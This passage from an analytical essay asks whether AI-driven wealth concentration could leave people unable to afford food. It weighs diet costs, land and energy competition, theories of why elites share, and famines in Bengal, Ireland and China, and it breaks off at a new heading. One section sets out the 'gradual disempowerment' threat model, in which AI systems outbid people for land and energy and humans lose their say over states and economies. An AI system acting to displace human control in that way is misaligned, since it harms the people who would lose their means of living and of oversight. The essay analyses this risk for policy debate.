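| Healthy diet, for the 2.69 billion who cannot afford it | $4.2 trillion | 2.1% | 0.21% | 4.2% |
| Healthy diet, for all 8.2 billion people | $12.9 trillion | 6.4% | 0.64% | 13% |
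| Healthy diet and other basics, for all 8.2 billion | $25 trillion | 12% | 1.2% | 25% |

This arithmetic is the best argument against the claim that AI could concentrate wealth so far that much of humanity is left without food. Suppose that output grew tenfold, an elite took half of it, and nobody else could buy any food. Feeding the entire world a healthy diet would cost the elite about 1.3 per cent of its income. Providing the other basics too would cost 2.5 per cent, which is a smaller share than many people already give to a church. Even in the last column, which is closer to Carvalho's scenario of shrinking output, the world could afford to feed everyone, though the cost to taxpayers would be noticeable. Mass hunger in a rich AI economy would therefore occur only if almost nobody with money was willing to pay for food or if something stopped the food from reaching people.

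Published estimates of the cost of ending hunger are much lower. They vary a lot, but all are small relative to the world economy. UN News' *Ending world hunger costs less than 1% of military spending* (2025) gives $93 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. (The headline compares one year of food spending with ten years of military budgets. The figure is about 4 per cent of one year's military spending.) A page from the World Economic Forum (2015) reports an earlier UN figure of $267 billion, of which $116 billion was cash to lift everyone to $1.25 a day and the rest was investment in things like irrigation and rural credit. IISD's *Ending world hunger is within reach* (2016) put the extra spending needed at only $11 billion a year. Much of the variation comes from scope, because topping up selected programmes costs far less than paying every poor person on Earth.

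### What the sum leaves out

Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives world output as $123.6 trillion in market dollars, while the $4.2 trillion bill is in PPP dollars. Dividing the bill by output gives 3.4 per cent, which is too high, because a PPP dollar's worth of food in a poor country often costs a foreign donor well under one market dollar. At 40 cents per PPP dollar, the bill would be $1.7 trillion, or 1.4 per cent of output.

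A single average price also hides large regional differences. Raja (2026), in *UN: One-third of humanity priced out of healthy diets, warns report*, puts the cost of a healthy diet in the Caribbean at 6.04 PPP dollars a day, twice the North American figure. The 2025 costs are extrapolations that assume healthy food prices rose as fast as food prices in general.

The calculation also assumes that prices stay fixed. If 2.69 billion people could suddenly pay for vegetables, fish and milk, their demand would push up the prices of all three until supply caught up. Mishra, Sulser and colleagues use a model of world farming in *Affordability and nutritional challenges for the future of EAT diets* to estimate how prices would change if whole populations changed their diets. Any serious estimate of what a healthy diet for everyone would cost needs a similar step.

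Somebody also has to find the people who need help, get money or food to them, and keep officials from stealing it. Giving to everyone avoids having to find the needy but raises the cost to the figure in the next row of the table. In a war, aid may not reach people no matter how much money is available.

The last omission is geography, since a tenfold rise in world output would probably not be tenfold everywhere. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculated in October 2026 that 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of global growth, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). If growth from AI were as concentrated, the countries that gained most could easily afford a fifth of 1 per cent of world output, but a poor country could not raise that sum at home.

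### When somebody richer wants the same field

The table would also mislead if the machine economy made food itself dearer. Food needs land, water, energy and fertiliser, and a data centre or a solar farm needs some of the same things. How far would prices rise if rich buyers took part of the supply? A rough formula is

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p} \approx \frac{x}{e_s + e_d}$$

where $x$ is the share of the world's food calories that somebody diverts to another use, $e_s$ is the percentage by which farmers raise output when the price goes up by 1 per cent, and $e_d$ is the percentage by which people cut back. Both responses are small. Farmers need time and land, and people have to eat. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker, in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (2013), estimated them at roughly 0.1 and 0.05 for the main staple crops.

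The American law that requires fuel companies to use ethanol diverted about 5 per cent of the calories the world gets from these crops. For a diversion of that size, the formula gives a price rise of about a third. The paper's own estimate was about 30 per cent, or 20 per cent after allowing for the ethanol by-products that farmers feed to animals. With these elasticities, farmers would replace two thirds of the diverted calories by growing more. The other third would come from people eating less or feeding less to livestock, and those who cut back on grain are mostly short of money.

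Ethanol is a good precedent because rich countries' motorists bid against poor countries' eaters without meaning them any harm. American distillers used about 6 per cent of the country's corn crop in 2000 and nearly a quarter by 2007–08. World food prices more than doubled between 2002 and the middle of 2008, and economists still disagree about how much of this was due to biofuels:

- Donald Mitchell of the World Bank, in *A Note on Rising Food Prices* (2008), attributed 70 to 75 per cent of the increase to biofuels and their consequences.
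- Mark Rosegrant of the International Food Policy Research Institute, in *Biofuels and Grain Prices* (2008), attributed 30 per cent of the rise in grain prices from 2000 to 2007 to faster growth in demand for biofuels.
- The US National Research Council, in *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2011), put the contribution to the 2007–09 price rise at 20 to 40 per cent.

Mitchell's number is so high because he subtracted the effects of higher energy prices and a weak dollar, then attributed most of the remaining price rise to biofuels, including the effects of low grain stocks, speculation and export bans. Rosegrant ran a model with and without the extra biofuel demand, which isolates the effect of biofuels better but may miss the panic that followed. The panic was clearest in rice. Hardly anyone makes fuel from rice, but its export price roughly tripled in about half a year because India, Vietnam and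 other exporters restricted sales to protect their own people. About a third of the price rise seems a fair guess for biofuels' direct effect.

The effect on hunger is less certain than the effect on prices. FAO first estimated that the number of hungry people had passed one billion in 2009. In 2012 it revised its methods and found a much milder effect, partly because large countries such as China and India had shielded their consumers. The precedent supports the idea that richer buyers can outbid poor ones for food, but it also shows that governments can keep high world prices from reducing what their citizens eat.

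### What data centres take now

So far, AI competes very little with farming for energy and water. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, and expected this to reach about 945 by 2030. It put their water consumption at around 560 billion litres a year. Farms withdraw about five thousand times as much. A data centre could still leave less water for farms that share a shrinking aquifer with it, but cooling water is very unlikely to cause a global food shortage.

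Data centre buildings themselves would also take up little farmland. Meta is building one of the largest data centres in the world on 2,250 acres of former farmland in Louisiana. A thousand sites of that size would cover about 0.9 million hectares, or 0.06 per cent of the world's cropland. Corn grown for ethanol in the United States takes up roughly ten times as much land.

Powering the machines could take far more land than housing them. A solar farm in a sunny place yields about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At that rate, generating all the electricity the world now uses would take around 32 million hectares of panels, an area equal to 2 per cent of cropland. Generating ten times as much would take an area equal to 20 per cent. Developers could put many of the panels in deserts, but flat farmland near a city and a power line is often cheaper to build on. Roberts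 and Schlenker estimated that taking 5 per cent of crop calories out of production would raise prices by 30 per cent. Competition for land is therefore a reasonable worry if the machine economy grows much larger, as in Barnett's modelling, but it does little to explain why people go hungry today.

Energy can affect food sooner, through fertiliser. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser with natural gas, which power stations also burn to run data centres. Higher energy prices make fertiliser and food more expensive (IMF, 2026). The 2026 war in the Middle East gives a sense of the possible scale. Before the war, UN agencies projected that 503 million people would be hungry in 2030. According to WHO, they now project 510 to 520 million, which is 7 to 17 million more because of the war. A lasting rise in gas prices caused by data centres could do similar harm.

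If such bidding raised crop prices by two thirds, a healthy diet would cost about 18 per cent more, because farming accounts for only 25 to 30 per cent of what consumers pay, according to WHO. In an economy ten times as large, the cost of feeding the 2.69 billion people would rise from 0.21 to about 0.25 per cent of output. Food would have to become ten times as expensive to take the same share of income as it does now. A government or an elite that wanted to feed people could therefore still easily afford to.

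The same price rise is much worse for people who buy their own food. Suppose a family lives on $3 a day and spends $1.80 of it on grain. Grain goes through little processing, so its price follows crop prices closely. If crop prices rise by two thirds, the same grain costs $3, leaving nothing for rent, medicine or cooking fuel. Bidding by the rich therefore barely weakens the argument that feeding everyone is cheap, but it makes more people depend on someone else deciding to pay for their food.

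### What AI could add, and who could buy it

AI may also increase the food supply. It could speed up plant breeding, forecast rain for farmers and run machines that weed and pick. But halving only the cost of growing food would make the healthy diet just 12 to 15 per cent cheaper, because most of the price is added after food leaves the farm. Halving all the costs after that point would make it 35 to 37 per cent cheaper. FAO (2026) attributes much of the high price of fruit, vegetables and animal foods to poor infrastructure, weak cold storage and unreliable power. Software can plan better lorry routes but cannot pave roads. Capable robots might pave them if somebody paid for the work in places where customers are poor.

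The recent past suggests that extra crops tend to go to people who can already pay. Project Drawdown reports that between 2010 and 2020 world crop production rose by 24 per cent, the calories available as food by 17 per cent, and the calories fed to animals by 31 per cent. Wasting less food would help, within limits. The News International's *Halving food waste can reduce hunger for 153m people* reports an estimate that cutting losses and waste by half would spare 153 million people from hunger by 2030, about a quarter of the 600 million whom FAO then expected to be hungry.

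A healthy diet costs 4.05 PPP dollars a day in low-income countries (Raja) and 4.20 in high-income ones (World Bank, *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?*, 2026). Yet 76 per cent of people in low-income countries cannot afford it. The World Bank describes a group of countries where the diet is relatively cheap but many people still cannot afford it, and attributes this to low or unequal incomes, which matches Sen's argument.

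Cheaper food could hurt some of the poor, because many of them sell it. Food insecurity is more common in the countryside than in cities. If robot farms abroad halved the world price of maize, a labourer in Nairobi could buy twice as much with the same pay, but a smallholder who sells maize to pay for school fees, medicine and the rest of her family's food would lose half her income.

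## Why an elite might stop providing for others, and why it might not

In an AI economy ten times as large as today's, an elite could feed everyone for about 1.3 per cent of its income. Whether it would do so depends on its motives. Several writers argue that past elites shared money and power because they needed other people or feared them, and that machines that can work and fight would remove both reasons.

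### Why nineteenth-century elites gave way

In 1832, 1867 and 1884, Britain's rulers extended the vote to mostly poorer men, who were likely to favour taxing the rich. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927. Between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced state pensions, minimum wages and insurance against illness and unemployment.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites gave more people the vote because they feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first such reform, told Parliament in 1831, "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." Years of riots preceded that reform, and a riot broke out in London's Hyde Park the year before the second.

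A frightened elite could have handed out money and kept its power, but according to Acemoglu and Robinson, nobody believes a promise of money that will lapse once the fear has passed. In a made-up example of their model, nine people in ten are poor and earn 1 a year, and the tenth is rich and earns 21, so the average income is 3. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt. When they can, a revolt would destroy half the economy and leave them to share the rest, giving each of them about 1.67 a year from then on.

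To prevent a revolt, the rich could tax all incomes at 80 per cent and share the proceeds equally, which would give each poor person 2.6. But they would do so only in years when a revolt is a danger. If that is one year in twenty, a poor person can expect an average of 1.08 a year and does better by revolting. If it is every second year, the average is 1.8 and the poor accept. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise to share believable even when danger is rare, because the poor majority then sets the tax every year.

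The model therefore implies that a constant threat of unrest can lead rulers to provide welfare without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. Its rulers answered unrest with Bismarck's welfare programme and kept most of their power until the country's defeat in the First World War.

Fear of unrest explains the timing of these democratic reforms better than moral progress does. Europeans were reading Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet the Swedish and German elites conceded full democracy only amid the turmoil of 1918–19. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values won British women the vote, but that reform had little effect on how much the rich paid. Still, four countries are a small sample, and historians who look for unrest can find it before many reforms.

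In this model, a rich person's income doesn't depend on poor people's work. When it does, the rich have another reason to share. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take this idea from the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to citizens because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

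If machines replaced only workers, an elite would no longer need people's labour but might fear revolution more. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the poor are most likely to threaten revolution when they have little to lose by it, for example in a recession. Mass unemployment would probably have the same effect. To stop fearing revolution, an elite would also need machines that could replace soldiers and police.

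### Carvalho's three amplifiers

Carvalho describes three processes that could magnify AI's effect on politics, starting with the concentration of economic power. Governments that want growth and want to stay ahead of rivals exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and help to finance them. The companies use their cheap capital to buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and other firms. They can also raise prices, because a customer that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its operations around one AI system can't easily refuse to pay more.

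As jobs disappear and income tax revenue falls, the government has to strike a deal with the AI companies to tax them more, which gives the companies a say in what it funds. Most other countries would be in a weaker position, because a foreign AI company could book its profits in a tax haven or threaten to withdraw its systems, which would work like a national strike. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that AI's need for computing power has already magnified the concentration of capital.

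Carvalho's second amplifier, the breaking of democratic and egalitarian institutions, matters most for hunger. He compares an AI elite with feudal lords, who took a great deal from their peasants but could not grow their own food. A lord also needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom obliged him to protect his workers. Carvalho contrasts this with a test that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has proposed for AI systems. The system receives $100,000 and has to design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the result, so the main person involved is the owner of the money.

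Robots could also replace soldiers. A country's military strength has always depended partly on the number and health of its people, which gave even harsh rulers a reason to keep them alive. AI could also make protest harder. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. He expects virtual worlds to keep other people too distracted to protest.

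He then imagines the rich leaving the market. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profits on food, clothes and servants, paying tax at several points. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make more robots, which would farm the family's land and run its house. Nobody would buy or sell anything, so the government would have no transactions to tax.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes this escape route. If a unit of capital yields $A$ in the market and $B$ in untaxed production at home, its owner moves it home once the tax rate exceeds

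$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{A-B}{A}$$

With $A$ at 10 and $B$ at 2, the government can tax up to 80 per cent. If robots raise $B$ to 8, it can tax only 20 per cent. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent tax would give each poor person 1.4 a year, less than the 1.67 they could get by revolting, so the vote would no longer be enough to prevent a revolt. But if robot guards ensured that only 30 per cent of the economy survived a revolt, instead of half, each poor person would get 1 a year after it, the same as before it, so the elite would not need to offer them anything.

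The idea of a self-sufficient household seems exaggerated. The family would still want chips, medicines and metals, and making everything itself would mean giving up the gains from specialisation. A government could also tax the land or the robots whether or not their owner sold anything. If the rich withdrew from the economy completely, they would do less harm than if they withdrew partly, because everyone else could go on working for each other as they do now. But people would go hungry if the rich kept too much of the land. The same problem limits Restrepo's argument about a zone without AGI.

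Carvalho concludes that an elite in this position would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It might also dismantle public health care, pensions and unemployment insurance. He doesn't expect conscience to prevent this, because people who never meet the poor, even as employees, are less likely to feel they share a society with them. This is plausible, but "no incentive" is too strong unless the elite feels no fear and no sympathy at all.

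His last amplifier is a collapse in human ability. One version of the AI program AlphaCode matched the median entrant in coding competitions, and a later one beat 85 per cent of entrants. Teenagers who hear this may decide not to learn to code. If enough of them make that choice, the same program might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without any improvement, giving employers more reason to use it. Young people also learn skills and work habits from neighbours and colleagues, so the decline could spread.

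Losing skills could make hunger worse, because people would find it harder to support themselves outside the machine economy. Carvalho's main precedents are colonialism and the fall in literacy after the Western Roman Empire collapsed. But he also reports a recent case that points the other way. After AI beat the best players of the board game Go, people studied its moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 a human player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

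### If AI is cheap and widely available

All this might change if anyone could run AGI on an ordinary computer. Carvalho thought this more likely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open model. If it happened, countries could have their own systems, and no company could threaten to cut them off. Economic power might still become concentrated among companies that sell AI applications, much as Google and Amazon made more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment.

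Cheap AI would replace workers at least as thoroughly as expensive AI. Carvalho thinks the winners would then be people with established networks and capital, who would need other people's labour just as little. But cheap AI could help some of the poor. A village that owned its land and could afford a few robots might grow much more of its own food, though a landless family in a city would gain less.

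### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that states and large companies look after people because people bring them taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, needs its people's taxes less. The intelligence curse is the hypothesis that those who profit from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people, as some rulers of oil states have.

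This leads them to reject the common reassurance that jobs will survive wherever people prefer a human to do the work. Parents may always want human teachers, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay for schools. Governments do so partly because educated workers produce more and pay more tax, and that return disappears if the pupils will never work.

Drago and Laine expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil states still need people to run the industry and guard the country, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI that can do every job would remove both the need for people and that reason to develop other industries. As a warning sign, they suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. But a large share from one source isn't enough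 to show that the curse has begun, because Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and its people have benefited.

Drago and Laine's argument about weapons starts in the Bronze Age. Bronze was scarce, so a small class of chariot-riding warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and Drago and Laine report that power then became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Military robots could have either effect. If only a few governments and companies can afford them, a small group will again be able to dominate everyone else, but cheap drones might arm ordinary people as iron did.

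In his essay *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expects that one to five years after AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, the outcome will be locked in. He assumes this and doesn't derive it. The later series named after the essay rejects the idea that the outcome is inevitable, and proposes strengthening democratic institutions and building technology that keeps people economically useful.

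### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that even the elite owners who win in the arguments so far might lose control. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. As AI takes over more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken, even if nobody plans it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other governments if it does the same.

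"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Or businesses might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because human customers account for a tiny share of spending.

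The bidding is the more convincing explanation of how people could go hungry. A shrinking share of spending doesn't by itself make food unprofitable to supply. If people still spend $10 trillion a year on food, somebody can make money selling it to them, whether the rest of the economy is worth $100 trillion or a thousand times that.

Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the usual remedy, which is for the government to tax AI and give everyone an income. The payments would keep people fed, but people would depend on the government instead of employers. Because the government would no longer need their taxes, they could not easily resist if it threatened to stop paying.

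Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. This is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička's stronger point is that people act on what they think is coming, as when depositors who believe a rumour empty a sound bank. People could therefore resist while employers and armies still needed them. If Drago is right about a lock-in within a few years, resistance would have to come early to work.

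### When paying is worth it to the elite

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, puts these forces together. Suppose full automation has made other people's work worthless to an elite. It pays for transfers if

$$C < pL + V$$

where $C$ is what the transfers cost in a year, $p$ is how much they reduce that year's chance of a revolt, $L$ is what a revolt would cost the elite, and $V$ is the most it would pay out of concern for others. $C$, $L$ and $V$ are shares of the elite's yearly income.

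In the table, the cost of a healthy diet for all 8.2 billion people comes from the earlier food calculations. The table assumes that the elite receives half of world output, that nobody else can buy food, that a revolt would cost the elite five years' income, and that the elite would give 1 per cent out of concern. The values of $p$, $L$ and $V$ are invented.

| Situation | Output compared with today | Cost, $C$ | Fear, $pL$ | Concern, $V$ | Does the elite pay? |
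|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Same | 12.9% | 3% × 5 = 15% | 1% | Yes |
| Growth is faster than the spread of robot guards | 10 times | 1.3% | 0.6% × 5 = 3% | 1% | Yes |
| Robot guards spread faster than growth | 2 times | 6.4% | 0.2% × 5 = 1% | 1% | No |
| Guards remove all fear | 10 times | 1.3% | 0 | 1% | No, narrowly |
| Growth continues after that | 20 times | 0.6% | 0 | 1% | Yes |

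Automation makes the elite safer, which weakens its reason to provide for others, while growth makes providing for them cheaper. The result depends on which happens faster. In the third row, if output grows at 10 per cent a year, the cost takes about 12 years to fall below the 2 per cent that the elite is willing to spend, and people without food would starve before then.

But the elite could provide something cheaper than a healthy diet. In the third row, giving everyone a diet that supplied only calories would cost about 1.8 per cent of the elite's income, which is just within what it would pay. So even an elite that cares little about others might provide something like the minimal benefit that Milanovic imagines, as long as it has some fear or sympathy left.

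The rule leaves out two things that would make hunger more likely. First, fear protects only people who could threaten the elite. American owners might worry about a revolt in Ohio, but hardly about one in Malawi, so the world's poorest people would depend almost entirely on $V$. Second, each owner would prefer the others to pay. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by treating the elite as a single player, but a real elite would probably need a government to tax all its members.

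### Whether owners need customers

Factory owners can't sell to people who have no money, but they wouldn't gain by giving those people money to spend on their goods. A baker who gives a jobless woman $3 to buy his loaf ends up with the same $3 and one loaf fewer. He would do better to trade the loaf with someone who has something to offer.

Owners could go on trading with each other. A mine could sell copper to a robot maker, which sells robots to a company that builds data centres, which sells computing power back to the mine. Drago and Laine suggest that demand from the rich for security, territory, pleasure or a colony on Mars could keep such an economy going.

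Switching to such an economy would be an enormous change, because consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, as Kulveit and colleagues note. Supermarkets, phone makers and landlords would lose much of their income during the switch. They might lobby for transfers to the poor, since they would gain from the spending while somebody else paid for it. The need for customers therefore gives only some owners a reason to support the poor, and only for a while.

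### Rivals looking for allies

Elites also compete with each other, and a faction that is losing may look for support among the poor. In 1867 the British Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli extended the vote more radically than the Liberal bill he had just helped to defeat would have done. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was mainly after new voters. The number of voters rose by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the countryside, where the Conservatives were strong, and they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and fought over its terms. Even so, competition between the parties produced a wider reform than either had first proposed.

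The poor were useful allies because they could riot and, once they had the vote, decide elections. If robots did the fighting, the poor would have only their votes to offer. Carvalho thinks the public may have to rely on divisions within the elite, but fears that AI could unite the elite by giving its members a common interest in ending elections. Milanovic expects some "techno-lords" to lead the discontented against others. This is at least as plausible, since being rich has rarely stopped people from fighting others who are rich.

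Rivalry between countries could have the opposite effect. Drago and Laine warn that a country which taxes AI to pay for a basic income may fall behind one that doesn't. The disadvantage looks small if the tax pays only for food. Suppose a country that invests 30 per cent of its output grows by 10 per cent a year, and growth is proportional to investment. If it moves 1 per cent of output from investment to food each year, an otherwise identical rival that doesn't will have an economy about 16 per cent larger after 50 years. That gap might worry military planners, but it would rarely decide whether a country survives. A generous basic income would be a much larger disadvantage.

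### Having enough

Abundance makes giving easier, since a billionaire who gives up 1 per cent of her income still eats as well as before. Some people expect abundance to solve the problem, because a person who has everything loses nothing important by giving some away. But it doesn't give that person a reason to give, and Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition have no natural stopping point. Two rich people can always bid for the same island, and two governments can always want the stronger army.

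Some of the debate about permanent inequality isn't about hunger. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to people being permanently on the bottom, however well they live. It criticises a scenario from July 2026 in which wealthy people buy up others' galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that is still rich by 2026 standards.

### Whether democracy would protect people

Voters who already have rights don't need to threaten anyone to get them. Most pensioners, for example, have no work to withhold and are unlikely to revolt, yet Carvalho cites research finding that higher Social Security benefits explain the whole fall in old-age poverty in the United States between 1967 and 2000, from 30 to 13 per cent. He also thinks that dismantling the welfare state is politically impossible at present. Support for pensioners is strong evidence against the idea that governments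 pay only for people who will produce something in return. It isn't conclusive, because pensioners paid in while they worked and today's workers hope to draw pensions themselves, and neither would be true of people who never had a job.

Governments can also take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that this can't happen, but their account of French history includes an example. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, new restrictions disenfranchised 2.8 million men the following year, and there was a coup in 1851.

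Elections could also continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians relying on AI systems for advice and for writing and carrying out laws, until neither voters nor politicians can follow what the state is doing. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* cites studies that show some early signs of strain, finding that language models can produce enough submissions to overwhelm the systems governments use to collect public comments. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils, because a random group of citizens would share the public's interests.

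Democracy probably offers good protection where it is already strong, as it did when Norway found oil. It protects hungry foreigners much less, because they can't vote in the countries that own the machines.

### A little generosity

If food becomes cheap enough relative to the elite's income, even a slightly generous elite could pay for other people's food. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a January 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes this case half in jest. Alexander points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. He writes that in a future of interstellar riches, the worst that could happen to an ordinary person is to own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

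The argument works with much less wealth than that. In the economy ten times as large as today's, people who received 13 per cent of the elite's income could cover the whole food bill by giving away a tenth of their share. The other owners could be completely selfish, as long as they didn't interfere. This makes starvation through neglect much less likely than if every owner had to agree. It offers less protection against deliberate exclusion, because someone powerful enough could stop the donors' food from arriving. Some people also enjoy having others at their mercy, so part of the elite could want others to be worse off.

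The very rich currently give a modest share of their wealth to charity. *Aligned AI is dual use technology* quotes a Forbes estimate that the 400 richest Americans of 2023 had given away more than $250 billion, less than 6 per cent of their combined net worth. Even if all of that money had gone on food, it would have covered less than two months of a healthy diet for everyone who can't afford one. Many billionaires have promised to give most of their money away when they die, which could raise the total considerably. But people need food every year, so unless those gifts went into a fund that kept paying, the hungry would depend on the generosity of the heirs.

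## What past famines and proposals for triage show

In many past famines, people with power knew that others were starving and had some means of feeding them. These famines offer evidence on whether elites provide for people, and on whether being useful as workers helps people get fed.

### Bengal, 1943

The Bengal famine killed two to three million people, according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. The official inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. Sen used the inquiry's own figures to add up the three harvests that fed Bengal in 1943 and the rice it imported. The total was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years but 13 per cent above 1941, when there was no famine. He then added wheat, allowed for population growth and left out the extra imports that came late in the year. Bengal still had nearly 7 per cent more grain per person than in 1941.

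But farm wages had fallen far behind prices. Around Bolpur, a day's unskilled work bought about 2.5 kilos of rice in December 1941 and about 0.6 kilos in May 1943. The wage had risen by a third, while the price of rice had risen more than fivefold. The government was printing money to pay for the war, and the soldiers, builders and factory workers who received it could outbid farm labourers.

A survey of 386 villages shows which families became destitute:

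| Main occupation | Families who became destitute, January 1943 to May 1944 |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Farm labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

Fishermen suffered partly because the authorities had removed boats from coastal areas so that Japanese forces could not use them if they invaded. Peasants and sharecroppers had their own rice to eat. Another survey, of five villages in the Faridpur district, recorded 40 per cent of farm labourers' families as "wiped off during 1943", compared with 6 per cent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families.

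Sen's supply figures are open to doubt, because nobody had measured how much old rice Bengal had in store. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, argues that food was short. Even a normal crop gave a man less than 2,000 kilocalories a day, so a small shortfall could kill. Officials blamed hoarders, but when 2,850 officials inspected 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah in August 1943, they found practically no hoards. Rice prices also fell less after the famine than they would have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks. One leading merchant put the shortfall at a million tons, roughly a tenth of what the province needed.

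Ó Gráda's evidence is strong against the idea that speculators caused the famine by hiding rice, but weaker against Sen's argument about wages. When Ó Gráda compared 24 districts, those with the largest falls in farm output did not have significantly more deaths, which he accepts as support for Sen's approach. He also agrees that the famine was avoidable and calls it "the product of wartime priorities". The war cabinet in London turned down repeated pleas for ships to bring grain.

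Those priorities also determined who ate within Bengal. Up to a million workers in Calcutta produced more than half of India's war goods. The government seized rice for the city's "priority classes" and sold it to them cheaply. Farm labourers were useful too, since they grew the rice, but there were so many of them that Bengal harvested the largest rice crop in its history in 1943 even as they died in huge numbers.

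### Ireland, 1846–52

Potato blight destroyed about a third of Ireland's crop in 1845, nearly all of it in 1846 and most of it in 1848. The poorest third of the population ate little but potatoes. About a million people, or one in eight, died, according to Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine*.

Ireland kept exporting large quantities of food during the famine, mainly to Great Britain, according to UK Parliament's *The Great Famine*. Historians still disagree about how much this mattered. History Ireland's *Food Exports from Ireland 1846-47* describes a traditional view that exports were a major cause of the deaths, and an opposing view that keeping the food would not have made up for the lost potatoes. In 1847 Ireland imported far more grain than it exported, but much of the imported grain did not arrive until spring. Keeping food in the country during the winter of 1846–47 would probably have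 saved many lives, though someone else would have had to pay for it because the labourers had no money.

Relief policy is better evidence of what the government was willing to do. The government began with public works, which employed 700,000 people at their peak but paid too little and kept underfed men outdoors in winter. In 1847 it switched to soup kitchens, which fed three million people a day at their peak. RTÉ calls them probably the most successful measure of the famine, yet the government closed them that August with part of their budget unspent. It then left relief to workhouses funded by local taxpayers. About a quarter of the famine's victims died in these workhouses. People who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give it up to qualify for help, so they lost the means to feed themselves later.

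Money was not the main obstacle. In *Why Ireland Starved*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr compares the roughly £9.5 million the British Treasury spent on relief with the £69 million Britain spent on the Crimean War a few years later. Ó Gráda attributes part of the policy to a belief among ministers that God had sent the blight to cure Irish overpopulation, and to a fear that too much kindness would stop the Irish from learning their lesson. An elite's concern for others therefore depends on its beliefs about them as well as its wealth.

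### China, 1959–61

The Chinese famine of 1959-1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside. Harvests fell, and the state took large amounts of grain to feed city workers, build reserves and pay for foreign machinery. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that villages still kept, on average, almost three times the food they needed to avoid mass deaths, so some must have had far less than others. More people died in the provinces that grew more food per person.

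Meng and her colleagues attribute this to how the state set its demands. Officials decided in advance how much grain to take from each region, based on past harvests, and could not easily change the amount when the crop failed. Suppose they meant to leave every peasant 200 kilos. They expected a fertile region to grow 400 kilos per person, so they set its quota at 200. They expected a poor region to grow 240, so they set its quota at 40. If both harvests were then a quarter smaller than expected, the fertile region would grow 300 kilos per person and keep only 100, while the poor one would grow 180 and keep 140.

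Meng and colleagues estimate that this rule explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Local officials had exaggerated harvests, so the estimate uses harvests reconstructed from weather, soil and other data. Other causes, including political zeal, could account for the remaining deaths.

Peasants could not make up for the state's mistake because the government had banned grain markets and private stores of grain, stopped people from leaving, and made them eat in communal kitchens. They grew food but depended on a single distributor to give some of it back. People living on a government income in an automated economy would also depend on a single provider, though they could spend the money in different shops.

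### The Hunger Plan

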